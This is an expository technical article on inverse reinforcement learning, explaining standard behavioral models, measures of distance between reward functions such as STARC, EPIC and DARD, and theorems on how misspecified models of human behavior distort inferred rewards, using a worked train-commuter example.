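# Robustness of inverse reinforcement learning to misspecified models of human behavior

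## Inferring a reward from behavior, and the assumptions it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from how they act. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each step of a task, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. IRL instead takes the behavior of a demonstrator, the person or agent being observed, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

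Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples. Some AI safety researchers, most prominently Russell, have also proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. But inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how their wants lead to actions, and every such assumption simple enough to compute with is partly false. Some of these false assumptions do little harm to the inferred reward, while others make it useless.

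### The demonstrator's situation

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s, and the demonstrator takes an action a. The transition dynamics, written τ, are the probabilities with which that action leads to each possible next state s′. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the demonstrator got there. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to the step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward's weight for each step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return J(π) is the discounted total it earns on average:

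J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t.

Suppose a commuter changes trains once on the way to work, at either North station or South station. The first leg gives no reward. At North, a local train always gives a reward of 2, while an express gives 2.5 on the 80% of days when it is on time and 0 when it is late. At South, a fast train gives 2 and a slow one gives 0. The trip ends after the second leg.

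The optimal Q-function, Q⋆(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible ever after. It satisfies

Q⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′)]

so one can compute it backwards from the end of the trip. At North the local has a value of 2, and so does the express, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. At South the values are 2 and 0. Either station offers 2 to a traveler who then picks a best train, and so from home each route has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

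In IRL the rewards in this story are the unknowns. The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the inferring, has the states and actions, usually τ and γ as well, and a record of what the commuter did. Bayes' rule shows what is still missing. For observed state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, the probability of a candidate reward function R is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

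P(R) is the prior, the weight given to R before seeing any data. Every other factor is the probability that someone with reward function R would act as the commuter did. The record of the commuter's actions doesn't contain these probabilities, so the learner must assume a behavioral model, which is a function from reward functions to policies. Methods that avoid Bayes' rule also need one, because they must decide which rewards count as explaining a policy.

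### Optimal and noisily optimal demonstrators

According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most current algorithms rest on one of three behavioral models. The oldest is optimality, used in Ng and Russell's paper, which assumes that the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q⋆. Even when this assumption is true, many rewards fit the observed behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards that separate the observed policy from the alternatives as sharply as possible. The optimality model also doesn't allow for mistakes by the demonstrator.

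Ramachandran and Amir made room for them. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), let the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′))

with the sum running over all actions a′ available in s. This is Boltzmann rationality, and the operation that turns the values into probabilities is a softmax. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. The exponential form did not come from a study of human choice. Ramachandran and Amir adopted it because it fitted their assumptions and was "easy to reason with".

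Ramachandran and Amir's own experiments were, in effect, an early test of the model on demonstrators that did not choose by its exponential formula. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of agent. One learned by trial and error and stopped somewhat short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The rewards that Ramachandran and Amir inferred were still closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies computed from them lost less value. However, both agents were close to optimal, which made the test easier.

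With two options the Boltzmann formula is simple enough to invert by hand. Dividing the probability of A by that of B cancels the sum and leaves

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β (Q⋆(A) − Q⋆(B)))

and therefore

Q⋆(A) − Q⋆(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β.

Suppose the commuter at South takes the fast train on 88% of mornings and the slow one on 12%. The ratio is 7.33, and its natural logarithm is 1.99. Learners that make different assumptions about the commuter infer different rewards from these same choices. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that the fast train is worth about 2 more than the slow one, which is correct in this example. A learner that assumes β = 2 expects less noisy choices, so it infers a gap of only about 1. A learner that assumes strict optimality infers a gap of 0, because an optimal commuter who sometimes takes each train must value them equally. A learner that assumes the commuter tends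 to pick the worse option, with the same noise as at β = 1, infers that the slow train is worth about 2 more.

The disagreement between β = 1 and β = 2 is the mildest of these, since halving every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for the maximum causal entropy model, where the policy depends on the reward only through its product with the noise parameter, so a wrong noise level rescales the inferred reward. The scale still matters when the learner combines the inferred reward with information from another source. If a supplement for the fast train costs the commuter 1.5 in the same units, the train is worth the supplement when the gap is 2 but not when it is 1.

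### Maximum causal entropy

The third standard model came out of work by Brian Ziebart and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon University. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presented an early version, which assigned probabilities to whole sequences of decisions. Gleave and Toyer explain that extending its formula to cases where chance affects the outcome can give a risky shortcut a high probability merely because its reward is high when it succeeds, as though the demonstrator could choose the outcome. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixed this by conditioning each action only on what the demonstrator has seen so far. Ziebart developed the idea in his thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

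In this model the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step:

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)))]

Here H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely, and α is the weight of the bonus. The best policy for this objective is again a softmax, with 1/α in the place of β, but a softmax of a different quantity, the soft Q-function:

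Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ α ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / α)]

This equation replaces the maximum in the equation for Q⋆ with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Ziebart and colleagues note that putting the maximum back gives the standard procedure for computing an optimal policy. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes noisy choices but values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal, whereas a maximum causal entropy demonstrator accounts for the randomness of its later choices when it values an action.

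The two models agree at South station, where nothing follows the choice of train, but they differ at home. Q⋆ is 1.8 for both routes, so a Boltzmann-rational commuter goes north half the time, whatever β is. In the other model, with α = 1, North's two equally good trains give it a soft value of ln(e² + e²) = 2.69, while South, with one good train and one poor one, has ln(e² + e⁰) = 2.13. Discounting by 0.9 gives 2.42 and 1.91, and a softmax of those sends the commuter north about 62% of the time. This model favors North because a careless choice of train does no harm there, whereas at South it can put the commuter on the poor train. Skalse and Abate defend the model as a description of human behavior on roughly these grounds, since people with limited attention presumably avoid plans that a single mistake would spoil.

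Ziebart and colleagues had a different justification. They looked for the policy that matches certain averages in the demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible, and they proved that it has the smallest worst-case error, on a logarithmic scale, in predicting actions. This guarantee about prediction does not require people to value randomness. In a simulated test, they trained a helicopter controller on five flawed attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long. Their maximum causal entropy controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, while a rival method that sought a cost function under which the flawed flights were optimal performed poorly. However, the flaws were random noise that the experimenters had added to an optimal controller, which is the kind of error that a softmax describes well.

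Economists independently developed the same mathematics in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that in both fields the policy is a softmax of values that satisfy the soft equation above.

### When the assumed model is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the definition of misspecification that most of the later theory uses. Let R⋆ be the demonstrator's true reward function and g the process that actually turns reward functions into behavior, so the learner observes g(R⋆). The learner assumes a behavioral model f and, with enough data, settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the observed behavior if f were true, meaning f(R′) = g(R⋆). The model is misspecified whenever f differs from g.

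Suppose the commuter behaves as the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 describes, but the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. At the first decision, 62% of trips go north. Inverting the Boltzmann formula gives ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5, so the learner infers that the northern route is worth about half a unit more, perhaps because the commuter likes the view, when the commuter has no such preference. More data will not correct the mistake, because 62% is the true frequency and the learner already fits it exactly.

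Models of human demonstrators are almost certain to be somewhat misspecified. Skalse and Abate point to measurable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models, and they expect that no behavioral model will ever be entirely correct outside narrow domains. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops even the assumption that a person has one fixed policy, because people may still be learning the task while the algorithm observes them. It therefore matters how far f can be from g before R′ is too inaccurate to be useful, and determining this requires a standard for when two reward functions are close enough.

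### Copying a demonstrator and learning what they want

How much an error in the inferred reward matters depends on how the reward will be used. In imitation, the reward is a means of finding a policy that does as well as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, even though it may not recover that reward. Their proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of each step, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its average discounted feature totals, so any policy that matches the demonstrator's averages has the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

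No such shortcut exists when the aim is to learn what someone wants, whether to understand them or to act for them in situations they never demonstrated, because the reward function is then the intended result. Steinhardt and Evans warned about this use in a 2017 essay, "Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning". They listed three things a learner can get wrong about a person: which actions are open to them, what they know, and what long-term plans they are following. For example, suppose someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes they knew cannot conclude that they wanted a drink there, and may infer that they wanted a walk.

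They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last one. A noisily optimal agent who cared about the task would most likely do it on the first day. After watching her wait for six days, a learner that assumed Alice was noisily optimal was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she did it on the last day, the estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second learner, which allowed for Alice giving extra weight to immediate costs, never became confident that she did not care about the task.

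Better prediction does not reliably fix this. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. The true theory could predict all of them, but a few small errors in its details would drop it below 99%, and a learner that selects for accuracy would then discard it. Steinhardt and Evans consider it a reasonable objection that real behavior is richer than this, and that the way a person works would reveal what the work is for, but they doubt that it settles the matter. They point to language modeling, where linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored the trees predicted text better. The wrong theory also makes imitation worse when circumstances change, because a learner that infers that the person enjoys boring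 work will predict more of it even after a shortcut to the goal opens up.

Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is a smoker named Bob, who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behavior accurately across a wide range of imagined situations, but an assistant should treat him very differently depending on which is true. They argue that standard IRL would fail to find Bob's true values even with unlimited data from such situations. They mention a possible solution, giving more weight to choices people make after long reflection or after trying the alternatives, but they regard turning that into a safe and workable algorithm as an open problem.

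## When an inferred reward is close enough to the true one

An inferred reward is close enough to the true one if it can replace it for the intended purpose, which is usually finding a policy that earns a lot of the true reward. Skalse and Abate use two standards. Under the looser standard, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. The stricter standard requires the same policy order, meaning that both functions rank all policies the same way by expected return.

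Suppose a bus also leaves South station, and the commuter's rewards for the fast train, the bus and the slow train are (2, 1, 0). A learner that infers (2, 0, 1) has the right optimal policy, which is to take the fast train, but the wrong policy order, because it puts the slow train above the bus. A learner that infers (2, 1.9, 0) ranks the three options correctly but still has the wrong policy order, because policies can randomize. Under the true rewards, a coin toss between the fast and slow trains is as good as the bus, but under the inferred rewards the bus is worth 1.9 and the coin toss is worth 1. The policy order therefore reflects how much better one option is than another.

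Someone who can compute the best policy exactly needs only the looser standard, that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. In practice, reinforcement learning often does not find the best policy, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

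### Changes that leave the policy order alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, and neither does potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Suppose North station has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The leg from home to North then gains 0.9, and every train out of North loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the gain. In general, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the expected potential of the starting state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition dynamics are.

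S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward fixed. The express from North, with rewards of 2.5 and 0, has an expected reward of 2. A reward of 3 on the 80% of days when it is on time and −2 on late days has the same expected reward (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2), and so does a reward of 2 every day. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens, such as a jump from home straight to work.

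Skalse and Abate proved that, for given τ and γ, two reward functions have the same policy order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy makes each transition (s, a, s′), with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. Visits to a state have to balance departures from it, and the split between next states has to follow τ. Shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that these constraints cancel out. Apart from these changes, occupancy measures vary freely enough that two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

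Shaping depends on the discount factor γ and redistribution depends on the transition function τ, so two rewards that are equivalent in one setting may not be equivalent in another.

Many more changes preserve only the optimal policies. To make one, pick any new value Ψ(s) for each state, and then choose rewards such that

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were already optimal and strict inequality for the rest. The values Ψ are arbitrary, and so is the amount by which each inferior action falls short. This is why (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1.9, 0) both pass the looser test.

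### What perfect data can reveal

Even with the right behavioral model and unlimited data, a learner usually can't identify a single reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible. This set is called the ambiguity of the model, and it does no harm if every reward function in it would serve the intended purpose equally well.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The logarithms of the action probabilities give the differences between Q⋆-values within a state, as in the earlier calculation for the fast and slow trains, but not the overall level of those values. One number per state therefore stays free, and changing these numbers amounts to potential shaping. Redistribution doesn't change the policy because Q⋆ depends on the rewards only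 through their expected values. The commuter's choices at South, for example, fit rewards of (7, 6, 5) as well as (2, 1, 0) if the leg from home to South has a reward of −4.5 instead of 0. The whole trip by fast train is then still worth −4.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the maximum causal entropy model has exactly the same ambiguity. Since neither shaping nor redistribution affects the policy order, a learner that correctly assumes either model will learn the right order.

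Optimal behavior reveals less about the reward because it doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. A commuter who always takes the fast train would do so whether the slow one were worse by 0.1 or by 100. A learner that observes an optimal policy can therefore identify the optimal policies but can't rank the others, except in special cases such as a single state with two actions, where knowing the better action determines the whole ranking. The learner can identify all the optimal policies only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. If the commuter takes the northern route every day out of habit, the learner can't tell whether the southern route would be just as good.

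Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who makes none. The model ties the frequency of a mistake to how much reward it loses, so rarer mistakes must lose more. Skalse and colleagues found that, similarly, when people compare pairs of outcomes, noisy comparisons can determine more of the reward than noiseless ones, which show only which outcome is better. They stress that this relies heavily on the precise form of the noise. A wrong model of mistakes can therefore add error to the inferred reward.

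These results also assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Real data are finite records of what someone did, and an optimal demonstrator may never visit some states, so the data constrain the rewards there much less.

### From equivalence to distance

A test of equivalence has only two outcomes, so it can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. Making that distinction requires a measure of distance between rewards. The ordinary Euclidean (L2) distance, which treats each reward function as a vector of numbers, is a poor measure of how much two goals differ. The rewards (0.01, 0, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01) are only 0.03 apart, but they describe opposite goals, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) are 221 apart but describe the same goal.

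Another common check is accuracy on a test set, but a learned reward can pass it and still fail once a policy optimized for that reward reaches situations the test set didn't cover. Training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it with the true one is also common, but it takes a lot of compute, and a low score might be due to poor training rather than errors in the learned reward.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", constructs a family of distances to avoid these problems. Strictly speaking, these are pseudometrics, which can be zero between two things that are not identical, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains. This property is useful here because the distance should be zero between different reward functions that rank policies the same way.

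The first step in computing a STARC distance is to canonicalize each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all the reward functions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the representative with the smallest L2 length. If we treat the choice at South on its own, as a one-state problem that repeats every day, shaping adds the same constant to every option and redistribution does nothing. The smallest representative is then the one whose rewards average zero, so (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 1) becomes (1, −1, 0).

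Normalization then divides each result by its length, here √2, to remove differences of scale. This gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). If every policy has the same expected return, the canonical reward is zero everywhere, and normalization leaves it unchanged.

Finally, one takes half the L2 distance between the normalized rewards, which is 0.5 here. The result always lies between 0 and 1. For two nonzero canonical rewards, it equals the sine of half the angle between them, so 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, 0.71 to a right angle and 1 to exact opposites.

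In larger problems the smallest representative may be hard to find. An alternative is to fix any policy π, for instance one that acts at random, and replace each reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)]

where V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward under π. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. It requires only samples from the environment and an estimate of V^π, which standard reinforcement learning methods provide.

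### Bounds on the worst case

The case for measuring distance this way rests on what it implies about regret, the true reward that someone gives up by relying on the wrong reward function. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the inferred one, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. Suppose someone switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under R₂. The regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that every switch of this kind satisfies

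J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, at least one such switch has a regret of at least

L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. Completeness means that the distance is large only when the worst-case regret is also large. It also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards if each one gives all policies the same value.

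Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Soundness holds because, if two standardized rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same expected return under both. Switching to a policy that does at least as well under one reward can therefore lower the expected return under the other by at most twice that difference.

The daily choice at South is simple enough that we can work out the worst case by hand. The true rewards are (2, 1, 0). The regrets in the table are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies.

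| Inferred rewards (fast, bus, slow) | L2 distance | STARC distance | Worst-case regret | Regret of the policy that is optimal for the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 100, 0) | 221 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| (2, 1.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.24 | 45% | 0% |
| (2, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| (0, 1, 2) | 2.83 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 75% comes from switching from an even mix of the fast train and the bus to the slow train every day. Under the inferred rewards (2, 0, 1), both policies average 1 per day, so the switch looks harmless. Under the true rewards, it lowers the average from 1.5 to 0, a drop equal to 75% of the possible range of 2.

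Skalse and colleagues also proved that this family is unique up to constant factors: for any two distances that are sound and complete, each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. They describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards. That is fair for questions about whether an error vanishes or stays bounded away from zero, but the result is less helpful for interpreting a particular number. The constants depend on the environment and on the version of the distance, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are close to 1, so a STARC distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a loss of 10%. Two versions can even rank the same two inferred rewards in opposite orders.

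### EPIC and DARD

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, one of STARC's two predecessors. EPIC removes the effect of potential shaping by averaging over states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution, and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards. It does not use the transition dynamics, so it is convenient when they are unknown. In the paper's experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in unseen environments.

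However, EPIC can't recognize redistribution, which depends on τ. Adding 1,000 to the express's reward on punctual days and subtracting 4,000 on late days leaves its expected reward unchanged, but these numbers would dominate the correlation EPIC computes. EPIC also draws states independently of each other, so it includes transitions that never occur. Wulfe and colleagues objected in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

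Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from τ. It still removes only the effect of shaping, and impossible transitions can affect it. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed loop whatever the agent does. Two rewards are both zero on every step of the loop, so all policies are equally good under either, but the DARD distance between them is positive because they differ on transitions that never happen.

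Skalse and colleagues also compared EPIC, DARD and STARC on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Another version of STARC reached 0.873. STARC did better, though not by a huge margin, even though this test measured regret only for optimal policies, a laxer notion than the one behind STARC's theorems. Distances estimated from samples were much rougher. In a simulated robot-arm task, using a version of the distance that runs from 0 to 2, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates put the test rewards in the expected order, but their sizes were unreliable.

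### How strict the standard is

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret for EPIC, but theirs scales with the size of the numbers in the reward function rather than with the gap between the best and the worst policy. Skalse and colleagues object that those numbers can be huge even when there is little to gain or lose, and the bound then allows the learner to lose all of it. Scaling by the gap has a drawback too. If the commuter's true rewards at South were (0.01, 0, −0.01), inferring the reverse would count as the worst possible error, although the commuter barely cares. Skalse and colleagues respond that the absolute size of a loss depends on the scale of the reward and so isn't informative by itself. This is convincing when the inferred reward is used alone, but less so when the learner has to weigh it against something else in the same units, such as a supplement for the fast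 train.

The standard is also strict because it covers every switch that the inferred reward permits, including switches between two mediocre policies. In the table, (2, 0, 1) has a worst-case regret of 75%, but anyone who fully optimized it would take the fast train and lose nothing. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition of regret is "quite strong" and that a weaker guarantee might allow more permissive distances. So if a behavioral model fails the STARC standard, some way of optimizing the inferred reward could go badly, but a typical way won't necessarily do so.

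## How much a small error in the model can distort the reward

Given a way to measure the distance between two reward functions, one can ask whether a nearly correct behavioral model yields a nearly correct reward. Two groups have proved theorems about this that are compatible, although their conclusions sound opposed. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an almost perfect model can lead to a badly wrong reward. They consider such cases contrived, and they give conditions under which a small error in the model guarantees a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the reward. The commuter's choice of train can illustrate both results.

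### Errors in the model and errors in the reward

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by its parameters θ, a list of numbers such as the reward for reaching a goal. The learner has a record of states and actions and an assumed model π̃ that gives the probability of each action for each θ. It uses maximum likelihood, which means it picks the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable. The error in the reward is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ⋆.

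This measure does not account for how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform. Hong and colleagues chose it because people often infer a reward to use it in a new environment, and in some environments even a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss in performance. Without knowing the new environment, they could not prove a bound on performance.

They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's true policy π⋆ and the assumed one. In a state s it is

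D(s) = Σ π⋆(a | s) ln(π⋆(a | s) / π̃(a | s))

with the sum running over all actions. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and it becomes very large if the demonstrator often does things that the model considers nearly impossible. Hong and colleagues use two versions of it. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all possible reward parameters. The average divergence takes only the true parameters and averages over the states that the demonstrator visits.

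### A demonstrator built to mislead the learner

Hong and colleagues proved a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any such task, assumed model, data set and small number ε, there is a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. Every action in the data is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error does not depend on the learner seeing unlikely actions.

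Their example has a single state, and the action is a number a between 0 and 1. The reward is

r(a; θ) = a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

which is highest at a = θ. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality. The demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational, with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, they greatly overrate a minute interval of actions around one particular point, and their probability density there is a billion times what it should be.

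Suppose the interval lies around 0.99 and is 10⁻¹² wide. Even after its probability is multiplied by a billion, it is only about 0.06%, and the divergence from the assumed model is about 0.01. If the learner observes a single choice, at 0.99, it uses the assumed model and infers that the best explanation is a θ close to 1. But under the true model, a θ close to 0 is by far the best explanation, because only someone with such a θ has the spike at 0.99. The learner's error is therefore almost as large as possible.

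The general proof puts such a spike around every action in the data set and makes the spikes narrower as the data set grows. The proof depends on continuous actions because a density can be extremely high at a point while the interval around that point has almost no probability. The theorem's factor of one half is slightly too strong. If θ ranges from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, no true value can give a squared error above 0.25. The construction guarantees an error of about a quarter of the maximum, which is still very large.

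Hong and colleagues give two good reasons to think such a case is rare in practice. First, the demonstrator's bias has to occur at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Second, the data are unrepresentative, even though each observed action has the highest density. In the example above, the demonstrator would choose an action inside the interval only about once in 1,700 tries, and would hardly ever choose the actions just outside the interval. But the theorem still rules out any guarantee based only on a small divergence, so a guarantee also needs an assumption about how behavior depends on the reward.

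### When a small model error guarantees a small reward error

Hong and colleagues assume that the policy is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c > 0. Such a curve has at most one peak and no flat stretches. The spikes in the previous example violate this assumption because they make the probability of an action jump suddenly as θ changes.

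If both the true policy and the assumed one satisfy the condition, then

E‖θ̃ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average divergence and the expectation is over data sets that the demonstrator might produce. The reasoning is short when there is plenty of data. No model can predict the demonstrator's actions better than the true policy does. On average, the assumed model with the true parameters θ⋆ falls short of that limit by exactly D, so the parameters that the learner prefers can improve on θ⋆ by at most D. But log-concavity implies that θ⋆, at a distance x from the peak, must fit worse than the peak by at least cx²/2. Therefore cx²/2 ≤ D, which gives the bound.

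The choice between the fast and slow trains at South station shows how tight this bound is. Let θ be the gap between their rewards, and let the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, so the probability of choosing the fast train is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The curvature of the log-probability is the probability of the fast train times the probability of the slow one. It is 0.25 when the commuter is indifferent and falls to 0.045 when the gap is 3. If the gap is known to lie between −3 and 3, then c = 0.045 and 2/c is about 44.

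Suppose the true gap is 2. The learner's model predicts that the commuter takes the fast train on 88% of mornings, but the commuter is a little noisier and takes it on 85%. The divergence is 0.0042, so the squared error in the inferred gap is at most 0.19, and the error is at most 0.43. The learner actually infers a gap of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, an error of 0.27. The bound is useful here, but it gets weaker as the range of possible gaps grows. If the gap could be any number, no positive c would work, because the learner can infer very little about the size of the gap from a commuter who takes the fast train almost every day.

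Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity by saying that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again as θ rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they found a simple navigation task that violates it. An agent stands in the center of a 3 × 3 grid, and the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is optimal when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

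That pattern would arise if the upward route led to a choice of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, and the best other route were worth 6. If we compare only these two routes, a Boltzmann-rational agent goes up 95% of the time when θ = 1, 27% when θ = 5, and 95% when θ = 9. The learner can't distinguish 1 from 9 from this cell alone, so a slight error in the model elsewhere in the grid could determine which one it infers. This can happen without adversarial spikes, because in ordinary planning the same first step often serves quite different goals.

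Strong log-concavity also fails whenever different values of θ predict the same behavior. If θ listed the rewards for both trains instead of the gap between them, the likelihood would not change when both rewards rose by the same amount, so c would be zero and the theorem would give no bound. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that a learner with the correct model would recover exactly θ⋆ from the same data.

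*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under the maximum causal entropy model, exactly one reward function fits the demonstrator's policy once a weighted average of the actions' rewards is fixed in each state, for instance by giving the action of doing nothing a reward of zero. If the model is wrong, that reward function may not be the demonstrator's own.

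### Robustness to every nearby demonstrator

Skalse and Abate make no assumption of uniqueness and place a much stronger demand on the model. They call an assumed model f ε-robust to misspecification with the true process g if four conditions hold:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
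- f and g are not the same function.

The first condition, which is the most important, requires any reward that would explain the observed behavior under f to be close to the true one. The second ensures that the learner never sees behavior its model can't explain. The third requires the model to work when it is correct, which excludes cases where f leaves some behavior too ambiguous but g happens never to produce it. This condition also rules out assuming optimality in all but the simplest problems, because optimal behavior doesn't determine the policy order. For small enough ε, that assumption isn't robust to any misspecification.

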